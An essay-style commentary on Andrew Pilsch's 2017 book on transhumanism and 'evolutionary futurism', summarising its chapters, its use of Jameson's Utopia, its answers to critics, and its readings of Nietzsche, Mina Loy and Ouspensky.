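# Andrew Pilsch's "Transhumanism" (2017): Its Argument, Method and Structure

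## What is the book, and what is it arguing against?

Transhumanism is a movement, organised since the 1970s, whose members want to use technology to extend human lifespans, bodies and minds beyond their present limits. Scholars in the humanities have mostly disliked it. In *Transhumanism: Evolutionary Futurism and the Human Technologies of Utopia* (2017), the rhetoric scholar Andrew Pilsch argues that they gave up on it too soon. "Evolutionary futurism" is his name for an older way of talking about the future, in which our machines drive our evolution beyond the human. He treats transhumanism as one recent heir of this tradition, and he believes the tradition can help people imagine a political order other than their own. He does not ask the reader to believe the movement's forecasts.

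### The author and the book

Pilsch came to the subject from computing. He earned two bachelor's degrees at Georgia Tech in 2005, one in computer science and one in science, technology and culture, and then studied English at Pennsylvania State University. In his acknowledgements he recalls his parents telling him to finish the computer science degree when he wanted to switch (p. 206). The project began when his teacher Richard Doyle asked him why he didn't write a history of transhumanism (p. 205). Doyle directed the dissertation, *Transhumanism: Evolutionary Logic, Rhetoric, and the Future*, which Pilsch completed in May 2011, though his Texas A&M University staff profile dates the doctorate to 2012. He taught at Arizona State University from 2012 and moved to the English department at Texas A&M in 2015.

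Two people at Penn State influenced the book. Pilsch credits Doyle with pointing him towards the mystics who recur in it. Jeffrey Nealon taught a seminar on Fredric Jameson, the Marxist critic whose idea of Utopia Pilsch borrows.

The University of Minnesota Press published the book on 15 August 2017, according to Schweitzer Online's *Transhumanism*, a bookseller's entry for the hardback. The text runs to 203 pages before the notes:

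- **Introduction** (pp. 1–24). Pilsch defines his terms, answers the critics and argues that transhumanism is a kind of utopian thought.
- **Chapter 1, "An Inner Transhumanism"** (from p. 25). The poet Mina Loy and the mystic P. D. Ouspensky turn Nietzsche's Übermensch, his figure for what comes after the human, into a hope for the evolution of mind.
- **Chapter 2, "Astounding Transhumanism!"** (from p. 63). After opening with Francis Fukuyama's attack on the movement, Pilsch turns to the supermen of American science fiction around the Second World War and the fans who wanted to become them.
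- **Chapter 3, "Toward Omega"** (from p. 103). He sets a present-day plan to abolish suffering against the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who gave suffering a part in evolution.
- **Chapter 4, "Transhuman Aesthetics"** (from p. 139). The material here runs from transhumanist art manifestos to captioned pictures of cats.
- **Conclusion** (from p. 175). Pilsch looks for a politics in accelerationism, the view that the way beyond capitalism lies in speeding up and redirecting its technologies, and in its feminist relative, xenofeminism.

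Texas A&M University lists the 2017 Science Fiction and Technoculture Studies Book Prize among Pilsch's honours. According to SFRA Review's *Science Fiction and Technoculture Studies Book Prize 2019*, the University of California, Riverside, gives the award to an outstanding scholarly monograph on popular culture, especially science fiction, and the culture of science and technology. The "2017" is probably the year of publication, because the Science Fiction Research Association (SFRA) reported that Riverside presented the award at the association's 2017 meeting to Steven Shaviro for a different book.

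Ronald F. White was less enthusiastic in *Andrew Pilsch, Transhumanism* (2017), his review for the magazine *Choice*. He considered the book suited to "a rather narrow community of scholars", expensive at $108, "rife with 'isms'" and of no use as a textbook. The complaint about isms is fair. His claim that the more than 600 notes cite mostly work from the 1980s and 1990s seems less accurate, because works from 2000 onwards clearly outnumber those from these two decades in the notes to the introduction. White doesn't judge whether the argument succeeds. *An Ambiguous Utopia* (2019), a review in the journal *Science Fiction Studies*, concludes that Pilsch largely achieves what he sets out to do, but that his defence of transhumanist ideals is in some respects "less than convincing". The book also found a little wider readership than White predicted. *An all-too-human future* (2019), a review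 essay in *Contemporary Political Theory*, covers it together with one book on revolution and one on humanism.

### More's definitions

Pilsch takes his definition of transhumanism from Max More, a philosopher and advocate of radical life extension whose wording became a reference point for the movement itself. In 1990 More described transhumanism as a class of "philosophies of life" that seek "the continuation and acceleration of the ..." beyond its present human form and limits. They aim to do this through science and technology, guided by "life-promoting principles and values".

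More's 1996 version puts greater weight on reason and on particular inventions. Transhumanists, he wrote, use "a rational philosophy and values system" to anticipate radical changes in human life from neuroscience and neuropharmacology, life extension, nanotechnology, "artificial ultraintelligence" and space habitation. He called humanism "a major step in the right direction" that still carries too many outdated values. He keeps its trust in reason and its rejection of gods and worship, but drops the assumption that human nature will stay roughly as it is.

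Pilsch uses science fiction to explain the novelty (p. 2). In the classic American version of the future, technology advances but people remain recognisably like us, as the crew of the starship *Enterprise* do. In More's future, people themselves change in how long they live, what shape they have and how they think.

Pilsch moves without comment between a programme that people choose and a pressure that they undergo. In More's 1990 sentence, human beings deliberately do the accelerating, but in Pilsch's gloss they are "subject to intense evolutionary pressures" from machines they built to make life easier (p. 4). More's 1996 wording, in which sciences and technologies alter our lives, is closer to the gloss.

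### Where the word comes from

Pilsch's history of the word is scattered through the book, and its parts don't quite fit together. The oldest use he knows is an Italian verb, roughly "to transhumanise", which Dante coined in the first canto of the *Paradiso* for the change a man must undergo before he can look on heaven. The Canadian psychiatrist Richard Bucke used the verb in a 1901 book on mystical experience, and T. S. Eliot used it in *The Cocktail Party* (1949) for a soul that suffers on its way to God (p. 39). Pilsch adds that this doesn't make Dante or Bucke a transhumanist. He wants the verb because it connects the ambition to overcome the limits of the mind with the ambition to overcome those of the body.

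Pilsch gives more than one origin for the modern term. On page 1 he says the movement was "first named in its modern incarnation" by FM-2030, a futurist born Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself after the year he hoped to live to see. On page 39 he repeats that "transhuman" as a noun, and "transhumanism" as an ideology, came fully into the language only with FM-2030's work in the 1970s. But he also reports Doyle's discovery, among the biologist Julian Huxley's papers, of a letter from Teilhard that may contain the first modern use of "transhuman" (p. 119). On page 128 he writes that Huxley's essay "Transhumanism" was the first to put forward evolutionary futurism "under its modern name".

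That essay dates from 1957, well before FM-2030's books. In it Huxley proposed the word as a name for the belief that humanity can transcend itself as a species. Writers on the subject still open with its best-known line, "The human species can, if it wishes, transcend itself", as Joshua Frye does in *The Holism ± Reductionism Dialectic and Transhumanism's Terministic Screens*. So the claim on page 39 is hard to defend as a statement about the noun. The claim on page 1 is easier to defend if "modern incarnation" means the organised movement, because Huxley's idea was milder than More's. Huxley wrote of "man remaining man, but transcending himself", whereas More looks beyond the human form altogether.

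Although Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in the title of an essay, he has little part in the book's opening account. The index lists no reference to him before page 58, and so none in the introduction, where Pilsch defines the movement. Most of the references are in chapter 3, where Pilsch presents Huxley chiefly as someone who misread Teilhard. Pilsch objects there to Huxley's picture of humanity as the "managing director" of evolution (pp. 130–32), which he sees as the beginning of the movement's taste for elites and outstanding individuals.

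### The charge of neglecting the body

Early transhumanists wrote about the most extreme prospects as though they were common sense. Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), said in 1972 that he was baffled that anyone could deny it is better to live than to die. Pilsch reports on pages 2 and 3 that academic critics accuse transhumanism of reviving an obsolete humanism, retelling the Christian story of salvation with machines in the central role, and celebrating capitalism at its most brutal. He grants much of the last complaint, and towards the end of the introduction he accuses some transhumanists of having turned the movement into a "lifestyle brand". He tries to answer the other two complaints.

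The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles opened *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) by attacking Hans Moravec, a computer scientist who expects people to upload their minds into machines. Pilsch reports that Moravec was her first example of a transhumanist habit of declaring the body out of date, just as feminists were using questions of embodiment to contest patriarchy (p. 5).

Pilsch gives the charge of forgetting the body one sentence and doesn't answer it directly. He comes closest eight pages later, when he says that evolutionary futurism moves utopian hope "from the state to the body" (p. 13). On this view the future is made out of the body, so the tradition as a whole can hardly be accused of forgetting it. That may be true of the tradition, but it does little to defend Moravec. Pilsch has also already conceded a good deal by summing up the transhuman view of a person as "an information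 pattern" that happens to exist in flesh for now (p. 4), which is the view Hayles was attacking.

### The charge of being humanism over again

In *What Is Posthumanism?* (2009), Cary Wolfe objects to the philosophy underlying transhumanism. Posthumanism in academic theory criticizes "the human" as Renaissance and Enlightenment thinkers conceived it: a rational being, in control of itself and superior to animals and to its own body. For Wolfe, people arrive at that idea of the human by escaping or repressing their animal origins and by "transcending the bonds of materiality and embodiment altogether". On this view, anyone who now proposes to use reason to leave biology behind is repeating the same move with better technology. Wolfe therefore calls transhumanism "an intensification of humanism" and his own posthumanism its opposite (p. 5).

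Pilsch replies that Wolfe's description is "not entirely representative", since More also wants a radical change in what a human being can be and do (p. 6). He adds in a note that Wolfe traces transhumanism to ideals of human perfectibility, whereas More rejects perfection even as a goal and wants progress with no end point (p. 209, note 41).

This answers one item on Wolfe's list, but the list also included rationality and agency, which appear throughout More's definitions. At the start of chapter 1, Pilsch himself quotes Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and a leading figure in the movement, who credits it with "Enlightenment roots" and a "humanistic concern" for everyone's welfare. Since Wolfe, a critic, and Bostrom, an insider, agree on the movement's humanist origins, Wolfe is probably right about the organised movement. Pilsch's better defence is that the movement is only one branch of evolutionary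 futurism, and he needs the historical chapters to make that case.

### The charge of being a religion

Pilsch regards transhumanism's resemblance to Christianity as the major criticism of it and spends the most space on it (pp. 6–10). The science fiction writer Charles Stross jokingly called the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence supposedly escapes human control, "The Rapture of the Nerds". Transhumanists await the technologies that will make them more than human, much as Christians await the return of God. Pilsch admits that the transhumanist argument, at its simplest, is a faith that technology will arrive and save us. He extends the criticism to More, who is fiercely secular but hopes to replace religions with other systems that give life meaning. Pilsch compares this to alcoholics who transfer their addiction to the support group.

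In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble extended the charge back to the Middle Ages. He argued that people in the West have since looked to the useful arts to restore a perfection lost at the Fall. Noble thought the open link to salvation faded over the centuries, but the hope survived among the makers of nuclear weapons, spacecraft, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering. He did not discuss transhumanism by name, but if he is right, transhumanists have added nothing new. Pilsch answers that they have added two things.

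One difference is that transhumanists take technology into the body. In Pilsch's phrase, the human being goes from "tool user to tool imbiber" (p. 8). Most of the machines Noble discusses stay outside the body and satisfy the religious wish by analogy: the rocket rises as the saints rise to heaven, and the atomic bomb ends the world as God does in Revelation. Life extension needs no analogy, because its advocates promise people actual immortality. Pilsch cites the researcher Aubrey de Grey, who suggested in 2005 that a person might stay at a biological age between 20 and 25 indefinitely, and that technology for lives of a thousand years might be less than 25 years away.

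The other addition is the scale of the change, which Pilsch describes using the bioethicist Nicholas Agar's term "radical enhancement". It means raising important human abilities to levels that "greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". Agar explains the limit by comparing two runners. When Usain Bolt breaks a world record, we can imagine what his effort is like, even if our own bodies can't match it. Agar calls this accurate sense of what it would be like to do what we are watching veridical engagement. We can't have it with the Flash, a comic-book hero who runs too fast for the eye to see and sometimes fast enough to travel in time. By this test, robotic legs that let everyone run like Bolt would be borderline acceptable, and legs that let everyone run like the Flash would be unacceptable (p. 9).

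Agar drew the line to argue against crossing it. Pilsch uses the distinction to describe what transhumanists want. He leaves Agar's warning largely unanswered, though he reports that many in the movement consider it nostalgia for a life enslaved to ageing and death.

Pilsch's two additions show that transhumanism differs from the faith Noble described, but not that it is any less of a faith. A literal promise of eternal life is closer to Christian doctrine than a rocket is. The contrast between outside and inside the body also doesn't fully hold, since genetic engineering, one of Noble's own cases, already works within the body. Pilsch seems to recognize these limits. He writes of a body restored to "Edenic purity" and calls transhumanism a "mutation" in the religion of technology, which means it is still part of that religion.

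Pilsch insists that transhumanism puts humans in charge instead of God. Noble's inventors believed that they were carrying out God's plan. In "A Letter to Mother Nature" (1999), by contrast, Max More thanks Mother Nature for work that is "glorious, yet deeply flawed", complains that she lost interest in us some 100,000 years ago, and announces that humanity will now amend its own constitution, beginning with ageing and death. In Pilsch's summary, transhumanists mean to "make ourselves into gods" (p. 10).

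## What does it mean to call transhumanism a rhetorical mode?

By page 10 of the introduction, Pilsch has described transhumanism as a movement, a philosophy and a mutation in the religion of technology. He then takes up the claim, made by many transhumanists, that theirs is a way of living "at home in the future", and argues that they live there through language (p. 11). They insist that their future will really come, but Pilsch considers every future a "linguistic mirage" that people put together from their scientific knowledge and their hopes. He therefore studies how transhumanists talk in order to understand transhumanism.

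### From possible futures to a programme for action

Pilsch takes his idea of rhetoric from John Poulakos, who in 1983 defended the Sophists, the rhetoric teachers of ancient Greece. Poulakos stressed their use of *to dynaton*, "the possible". A speaker who uses it makes listeners want to be in another place or time, and so moves them from the actual world into a possible one. On this account, the Sophists aimed to present possible futures that people could want, rather than to change minds. Pilsch says he borrows only this technique and doesn't regard transhumanists as Sophists, or even as rhetoricians.

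Pilsch's term "rhetorical mode" draws on *The New Rhetoric*, a study of argument by Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, who observed that the way we formulate a thought affects how real, certain or important the facts appear. When speakers keep making the same choices of word, grammar and figure of speech, those choices form a pattern. Pilsch calls such a pattern a rhetorical mode and says that it turns the raw data of experience into a programme for action. The idea of a programme for action seems to be his own addition, since the sentence he quotes from *The New Rhetoric* concerns only how facts appear. He needs it to get from a study of style to a claim about politics.

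Pilsch's best illustration comes before he introduces the term (pp. 4–5). In the bestseller *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler argued that too much change in too short a time makes people ill, and wrote of a "disease of change". Robert Ettinger, in *Man into Superman* (1972), and FM-2030, in *UpWingers* (1973), drew the opposite conclusion from the same rapid change. They argued that a radical future was nothing to worry about and that a sensible person would welcome it. Pilsch suggests that they were answering Toffler, though he quotes no passage in which either mentions him.

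Pilsch also borrows a phrase from the philosopher Timothy Morton, who describes rhetorical modes as techniques for "summoning the alien". Transhumanists describe a very strange future and then make it sound less strange. Pilsch says they also make it sound inevitable (p. 12). This is a problem for his theory, because an audience told that a future is bound to happen can choose only whether to prepare for it, not whether to bring it about.

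### An older way of talking

According to Pilsch, transhumanists inherited this mode from evolutionary futurism, which he defines as "a set of rhetorical strategies" for depicting a future that our machines bring about by evolving us (p. 12). He finds it in avant-garde modernism, early science fiction, poststructuralist philosophy and the evolutionary synthesis in biology. He says the earlier writers cared most about the new philosophies and social orders that would follow once people had outgrown the human (p. 3), whereas transhumanists fetishize the technologies that are supposed to take us beyond it. He blames this fetish for their closeness to consumer capitalism.

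Pilsch reads present-day transhumanists alongside these older texts, most of which nobody has called transhumanist. He wants to find rhetorical choices that were open to earlier writers but that the movement never took up (p. 13). He also brings in philosophers such as Nietzsche and Gilles Deleuze, who wrote about the limits of the human without belonging to the movement. Sara Raimondi, in *An all-too-human future*, calls this genealogical work because it follows transhumanism beyond its usual sources. The method is good at showing resemblance. But Pilsch also calls transhumanism an "heir" of the older tradition, and to support that he would have to show who read whom, not only that the texts are alike.

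Pilsch draws mostly on published sources, namely poems and manifestos in modern editions, novels, philosophy, popular science and websites. His notes also cite one library collection, the Coslet Collection at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, for fanzines (amateur magazines by science fiction fans) from 1943 and 1944. He is careful with the fanzines, noting that no copies of one further title seem to survive and that it may never have existed (p. 218).

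Pilsch depended more heavily on the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages. He writes that he could not have finished the introduction, chapter 4 or the conclusion without it (p. 205). Max More's 1996 essay disappeared from More's website in 2014, and Pilsch quotes the 1990 definition from a later FAQ because the original isn't online (p. 207). The notes list no interviews of his own, though he mentions a Twitter conversation with one self-identified transhumanist (p. 23). "Archival" therefore fairly describes the fanzine research in chapter 2 and, more loosely, his recovery of lost web pages. The rest of his research is close reading of texts that any good library holds.

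A different choice of texts would have produced a different tradition. Frye devotes much of his hostile study of transhumanist rhetoric to J. D. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). Bernal wrote that man "must actively interfere in his own making", first by surgery and then by altering the germ plasm, and he imagined a "mechanical man" that would keep the spirit of our species but none of its substance. It would be hard to find an earlier text that better fits the definition on page 12, yet Bernal appears in neither Pilsch's notes nor his index. Including him would make the older tradition look much more like the present movement, and Pilsch would find it harder to argue that the movement has lost something.

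### The von Neumann example

Pilsch tries out the method on John von Neumann (pp. 13–16), whose 1945 report on a computer called EDVAC helped to establish the design that most computers still use. Von Neumann died in 1957, well before there was a transhumanist movement. Late in life he became interested in what living things and computers have in common, and the argument that Pilsch builds on this work goes as follows:

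1. In his theory of automata, von Neumann treated any sufficiently complex process, biological or computational, as a set of simple and partly independent units. The scientist must explain how each unit works, and then how the units combine into a whole.
2. If the same analysis covers organisms and computers, it may be possible to move a process from one to the other. The journalist Mark Ward later summed up von Neumann's insight as the idea that life is "a process not a property", which an organism keeps going by manipulating information.
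3. A process doesn't depend on one material. A popular saying, usually credited to von Neumann, has it that we can abstract life away from any particular medium.
4. In a 1987 manifesto for the study of artificial life, Christopher Langton replaced von Neumann's word "machine" with "algorithm", by which he meant the logic of an automaton whatever its material.
5. If life is an algorithm, people can edit it to improve its output, and the output is us.

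Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, another believer in uploading, start from about this point.

Pilsch quotes von Neumann himself only at the first step. He admits in a note that he can't find a source for the famous saying in the third step, and explains that much of what we know of this work comes from colleagues' recollections and from lectures and notes that Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death (p. 209). The example documents how later writers talked about von Neumann. That is useful evidence for a history of rhetoric, but it doesn't show that von Neumann was an evolutionary futurist.

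Pilsch has one more argument for calling him that. Burks reported that von Neumann wanted to build reliable computers out of unreliable vacuum tubes by organising the tubes better, because he hoped to make intelligent machines with the parts he had. After his death, engineers worked on better parts instead. From this Pilsch concludes that the early computers gave von Neumann a "mutated view of the human" and suggested an evolutionary leap in the near future (p. 15). The mutated view is plausible, but the leap doesn't follow from anything Pilsch quotes, because the story shows a change in an idea about people, not in people themselves. Better evidence is Kurzweil's claim that the first talk of a technological singularity came in a conversation between von Neumann and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Pilsch mentions this (p. 14) but treats it as a minor contribution.

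### What would not count?

In the definition on page 12, machines drive evolution. Mina Loy and P. D. Ouspensky, the main figures of the first chapter, put the evolution of mind first. Pilsch recognises the difference and calls their strand "inner transhumanism" (p. 26). He keeps them within the tradition by arguing that industry, cities and a newly connected globe put pressure on the modern mind. That argument fits the definition only if "our machines" can mean modern life in general.

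The publisher of Pilsch's book describes evolutionary futurism more loosely, as uniting texts that "anticipate a radical explosion in humanity's cognitive, physical, and cultural potentialities". This description does not name machines as the cause. Loy and Ouspensky fit it easily, but so would much religious prophecy and revolutionary writing.

Pilsch does not say in the introduction what would fall outside evolutionary futurism, though one can work out part of the answer. *Star Trek* falls outside because its people stay the same. The search for immortality in the epic of Gilgamesh also falls outside because it involves neither machines nor evolution, though Nick Bostrom counts it as a forerunner of transhumanism. A plan to improve humanity by selective breeding is harder to place. Its advocates want to direct evolution but don't need machines, so it probably fits the looser definition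 but not the stricter one. White notes that philosophers have long called the concept of transhumanism vague or vacuous, and evolutionary futurism is an even wider concept.

A middle version would serve Pilsch better than either. It would cover writers who say both that something will succeed the human and that modern technology, directly or through the life it creates, is pushing us towards it. This would include Loy, Ouspensky and Bernal but, on the evidence in the introduction, not von Neumann.

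### Utopia with a capital U

Pilsch must then explain why this way of talking is utopian when the people who use it say it isn't. In *H+/-: Transhumanism and Its Critics* (2011), a collection of academics' criticisms and leading transhumanists' replies, several of the academics called the movement utopian. Martine Rothblatt answered that transhumanists are "no more utopian or naïve" than the nineteenth-century pioneers who fought for railways, public health and universal education. Max More objected that a utopia is static, and offered his own word, "extropia", for the ever-distant goal that transhumanists pursue.

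Pilsch accepts both objections to "utopia" with a small u, which he says means the idle daydream that Rothblatt rejects or the finished state that More rejects. With a capital U, he uses the word as Fredric Jameson does, for a method of imagining ways of life beyond capitalism (p. 17). Jameson argued that a place can be a method only if it remains a fantasy that nobody can realise. Pilsch traces this idea to the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, for whom the thing we desire always moves away as we reach for it. The wish still moves people to change the world they have. Jameson also noticed that people can attach Utopian hopes to real things for a while, as they did to the internet in the early 1990s, before those things become ordinary facts. Since More's extropia also recedes for ever, Pilsch concludes that transhumanism "may not be utopian" but "is definitely Utopian".

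The comparison is ingenious and answers the charge that transhumanists want a frozen paradise, but it hides a large difference. More's goal recedes because people keep reaching earlier goals and setting new ones, so he expects actual results such as longer lives. Jameson's Utopia never arrives, and its value lies mainly in what it shows to be wrong with the present. Rothblatt's point, in Pilsch's own paraphrase, is that "what we talk about will happen" (p. 16). Pilsch therefore admires in transhumanist writing something close to what its writers deny about it. He is entitled to read them against their intentions, but the Utopia is then his interpretation of their work rather than their proposal.

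### From the state to the body

Older utopias were mostly plans for a society, and Pilsch thinks that the failure of the welfare state has left people unable to imagine another. He draws on several Marxist writers to explain why hope should move to the human being instead (pp. 20–23). His former teacher Jeffrey Nealon argues in *Post-Postmodernism* that capitalism used to grow by finding new markets and now grows by getting more out of the old ones, until "the final product, in the end, is you and me". The Italian theorist Franco Berardi adds that work now happens mostly in the mind, with people in quite different jobs all sitting at a screen and typing. Pilsch reasons that if the economy exploits the mind, a tradition devoted to expanding the mind could be an antidote. Raimondi, in *An all-too-human future*, considers this new function for utopia probably the most interesting turn in the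 discussion for political readers.

Pilsch looks to Jameson for support here too. In *Postmodernism*, Jameson described being lost in the lobby of the Bonaventure Hotel in Los Angeles, and wrote that the hotel's architecture stands as "something like an imperative to grow new organs" and to expand our senses and bodies. Nealon connects Jameson's related call for a "new mutation" with something like class consciousness. The media theorist Wendy Hui Kyong Chun thinks the new organs stand for our need to understand how we relate to society as a whole. Pilsch instead asks, "What if Jameson means this literally?" (p. 20). He then constructs a "transhuman Jameson" who believes that we must evolve in response to our media.

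Jameson's words give this little support. He wrote "something like an imperative", and he called the new dimensions of the body "perhaps ultimately impossible". His own remedy, as Pilsch reports, was "cognitive mapping", or learning to picture one's place in a system too large to see, which calls for better art and theory rather than changes to the body. Pilsch has stronger evidence in *Archaeologies of the Future*, where Jameson says that his kind of Utopian thinking is probably on the side of imagining the "post-human". But in a longer passage that Pilsch quotes from the book, Jameson complains that our boldest leaps turn out to be projections of our time and situation, so that the post-human seems "more distant and impossible than ever". Pilsch takes this to mean that Utopia is heading toward the posthuman, but it reads more naturally as an admission that we can't reach the posthuman even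 in imagination.

Pilsch partly concedes the point in a note, where he says he reads Jameson "contra his own assertions about his work" (p. 210). But his argument for moving hope from the state to the body would hold without the appeal to new organs, because it rests mainly on Berardi and Nealon.

### Transhumanism as a lifestyle

If the self is already a product, a Utopia located in the self is easy to sell. Pilsch sees this happening and calls the result a "domesticated" evolutionary futurism (p. 21). He attributes it to a credibility problem. Audiences dismiss the tradition's mystics as unserious and find its rationalists strange for taking something so far-fetched so seriously. Transhumanists who want people to listen therefore drop the most radical claims and keep the gadgets.

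His well-chosen examples include FM-2030's *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989), which contains more than two hundred pages of magazine-style quizzes with titles such as "How Fluid Are You?" and "How High Tech Is Your Attention Span?" Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman wrote a guide to living long enough to benefit from future life-extension technology. They also founded Ray and Terry's Longevity Products, which sold green tea extract and melatonin and urged customers to "reprogram your outdated system". Pilsch's harshest example is a suggestion from Silicon Valley insiders that boxes of Soylent, an engineered food supplement, might replace food stamps. The transhumanist he met on Twitter defined the movement as people who want to use technology "to help people". Pilsch regards this as ordinary faith in technology that retains none of More's wish to go beyond the human.

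The word "domesticated" implies that the radical version came first, but the dates fit this poorly. FM-2030, whom Pilsch credits with naming the modern movement, published his quizzes a year before More's 1990 definition, so the commercial strain seems to have been there nearly from the start. Pilsch distinguishes the two strains by their effect on the person, since Kurzweil's customers want the same long life that More does. Someone who buys the pills remains a consumer and adds "transhuman" to a list of preferences, whereas More's programme, if anyone carried it out, would undo the kind of self that buys things.

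### Rival readings of the rhetoric

Other scholars have studied the same rhetoric and are much less hopeful about it. James Herrick's *Visions of Technological Transcendence* appeared in the same year as Pilsch's book. As Sid Dobrin explains in *Review of James A. Herrick's Visions of Technological Transcendence* (2018), Herrick looks for religious themes in writing about human enhancement. He finds a connected set of myths that spread "a vision of inevitable technological transcendence", and he thinks some of their tellers are deliberately trying to replace existing religions. Herrick also separates techniques already used in medicine and biotechnology from popular fantasies about them. Dobrin, who says he has no interest in religion, values the book most for its account of inevitability.

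Pilsch and Herrick agree that transhumanists create their future in language, but Herrick wants readers to see through that language, while Pilsch wants them to use it. At least one reviewer thinks Pilsch succeeds, calling his book the essential handbook both for criticising this vision of the future and for turning it from something close to eugenics into something truly utopian. Still, Herrick's approach accounts better for a writer like Rothblatt, who presents the future as certain.

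Frye reaches a similar result using the critic Kenneth Burke's idea that any vocabulary acts as a screen, directing attention to some things and away from others. Like Pilsch, Frye also draws on Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca. He argues that once transhumanists describe the mind as software, the body can only appear as a container. Pilsch follows the same step from life to information through von Neumann, but he sees it as a new way of thinking about the human, while Frye sees a loss. Frye also quotes more of Julian Huxley's passage about humanity as managing director of evolution, in which Huxley says that man can't refuse the job, that it is his "inescapable destiny", and that the sooner he "starts believing in it" the better. Huxley leaves man no choice, which conflicts with the Sophistic idea of rhetoric as dealing in the possible.

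## How does the book trace the idea through modernism and science fiction?

Pilsch begins his history with Nietzsche because friends and colleagues who hear about the project ask whether it isn't "just the Übermensch" (p. 25). Transhumanists disagree about the answer. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) saw only "surface-level similarities". He read Nietzsche as calling for exceptional individuals to grow and refine themselves, not for technological change. Because transhumanists care about everyone's welfare, he thought they had at least as much in common with the English utilitarian John Stuart Mill.

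### The quarrel over Nietzsche

Sorgner (2009), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, replied that the posthuman and the "overhuman", his word for the Übermensch, are alike "on a fundamental level". Blackford (2010), in *Nietzsche and European Posthumanisms*, summarises Sorgner's further argument that transhumanists don't explain why they want posthumans, whereas Nietzsche's overhuman gives a purpose to scientifically minded people who have given up Christianity.

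Blackford was introducing an issue of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* on the question, and most of the contributors rejected the link. Pilsch attributes this largely to old fears about Nietzsche and Nazism and to out-of-date reading, which is a little hard on them. Hauskeller (2010), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, defended Bostrom by pointing to essential differences between the two ideas, and denied that the overhuman was an evolutionary idea at all. Sorgner (2010), in *Beyond Humanism*, answered that Nietzsche placed human beings between the animals and the overhuman. Nietzsche criticised Darwin for making survival the basic aim of life, not for believing in evolution. Sorgner granted that Nietzsche relied mainly on education, but argued that genetic enhancement is similar because in both cases parents shape a child who can't yet choose.

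Max More agreed with most of what Sorgner had written. Pilsch quotes More's view that transhumanism can be either utilitarian or Nietzschean, but leaves out the most useful part of his reply, *The Overhuman in the Transhuman* (2010). There More stated "with complete confidence" that Nietzsche had directly influenced the movement, because Nietzsche had influenced him. More's 1990 essay quotes Zarathustra's teaching that man is something to be overcome. Pilsch's genealogy usually has little of this kind of evidence about who read whom. More added that transhumanists borrow selectively and have no use for eternal recurrence, which Nietzsche considered inseparable from the overhuman and which leaves no room for progress.

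Pilsch makes a larger claim than either Sorgner or More. People have always wanted better and longer lives, he says, but the expectation that we will become unrecognisable to ourselves is new, and it "is not possible without Nietzsche" (p. 29). He illustrates this with a thought experiment from the Nietzsche scholar Ullrich Haase. An ape who thinks about the end of its species can't describe what will come next, but it can call the newcomer "the overape". In hindsight, we know that the overape is us (p. 33). In the same way, "Übermensch" names whatever comes after the human without describing it. The term therefore can't refer to a hero in a red cape, or to a teenager who reads Nietzsche and decides that he is the Übermensch.

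The illustration is good, but it doesn't show that Nietzsche was indispensable, because Haase's ape depends on Darwin's ideas at least as much as on Nietzsche's. Bostrom notes that after *On the Origin of Species* (1859) people could more plausibly see present humanity as an early phase of evolution. Pilsch also misstates Haase, who says that one concept replaces another, as saying that one dominant species replaces another. It is still disputed whether Nietzsche meant a new species. Manuel Knoll, responding to a later book by Sorgner, asks whether Nietzsche "toyed with" the possibility at some stages of his work.

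### Mina Loy against the Futurists

The poet and painter Mina Loy lived in Florence before the First World War and had affairs with two leading Italian Futurists, F. T. Marinetti and Giovanni Papini. The Futurists celebrated speed, machines and violence, and one of their manifestos gave women the job of bearing and fostering male geniuses. The critic Janet Lyon thinks Loy also turned against Nietzsche when she turned against the Futurists, but Pilsch argues that she was rejecting only people who read Nietzsche badly. Her biographer, Carolyn Burke, supports him. Loy read widely in Nietzsche, and in 1903 she was already complaining of occultists with a "somewhat sinister conviction of being supermannish".

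Pilsch uses Richard Bucke's theory of three stages of mind to describe what Loy wanted instead. Bucke held that animals are conscious and that humans can also reflect on their own consciousness. He thought a few people, including Buddha and Jesus, had reached "cosmic consciousness", a state in which they grasped the life and order of the universe as a whole and felt great joy and a heightened moral sense.

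Pilsch compares manifestos by Marinetti and Loy (p. 36). In his 1909 manifesto, Marinetti declares that "Time and Space died yesterday" and that speed has already brought us into the absolute. In "Aphorisms on Futurism" (1914), Loy writes that consciousness "has no climax" and tells her readers to let the universe flow into it. Marinetti thinks the great change has already happened and art can only destroy the past, whereas Loy thinks the mind keeps expanding and the human being is one stage in that process. The contrast is convincing and is the chapter's best close reading.

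"Parturition" (1914) fits Bucke's theory even better. The speaker is in labour, at the centre of "a circle of pain", and comes to feel part of a "cosmic reproductivity". She recognises the same movement of life in a cat giving birth and in a small carcass covered with flies. The poem has no machines in Pilsch's account, so he turns for those to *Songs to Joannes* (1917), a sequence about a failed love affair. In Song 25, people become machines, and in Song 29, "unnatural selection" breeds sons and daughters who "jibber at each other" in words that nobody can interpret. Pilsch reads these children as the coming overhumanity, as unintelligible to us as we would be to the ape.

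Song 29 could just as well be satire, since evolution "miscalculates" in it and the children don't seem to understand one another any better than their parents did. Pilsch also has to bring in the machines from a poem four places earlier. He quotes nothing to show that Loy had read Bucke, so he shows at most that they thought alike.

### Ouspensky and magic

The Russian mystic P. D. Ouspensky, who had trained as a mathematician, drafted much of *A New Model of the Universe* before the First World War. Pilsch dates the book to 1917, but it was published in 1931. In its commentary on the superman, Ouspensky complains that people had turned an old heroic figure into a saviour who would one day arrive and put everything right. He thought the popular idea of evolution repeated this mistake, with natural selection in God's place, and he objected: "Evolution, however it be understood, is not assured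 for anyone or for anything" (p. 45). In his view, living things can degenerate as well as advance, and people who want to become something higher must experiment on their own minds and feelings. Many of these experiments will fail.

This is a valuable find for Pilsch because it suits his view of rhetoric as an art of the possible much better than later transhumanists' certainty does.

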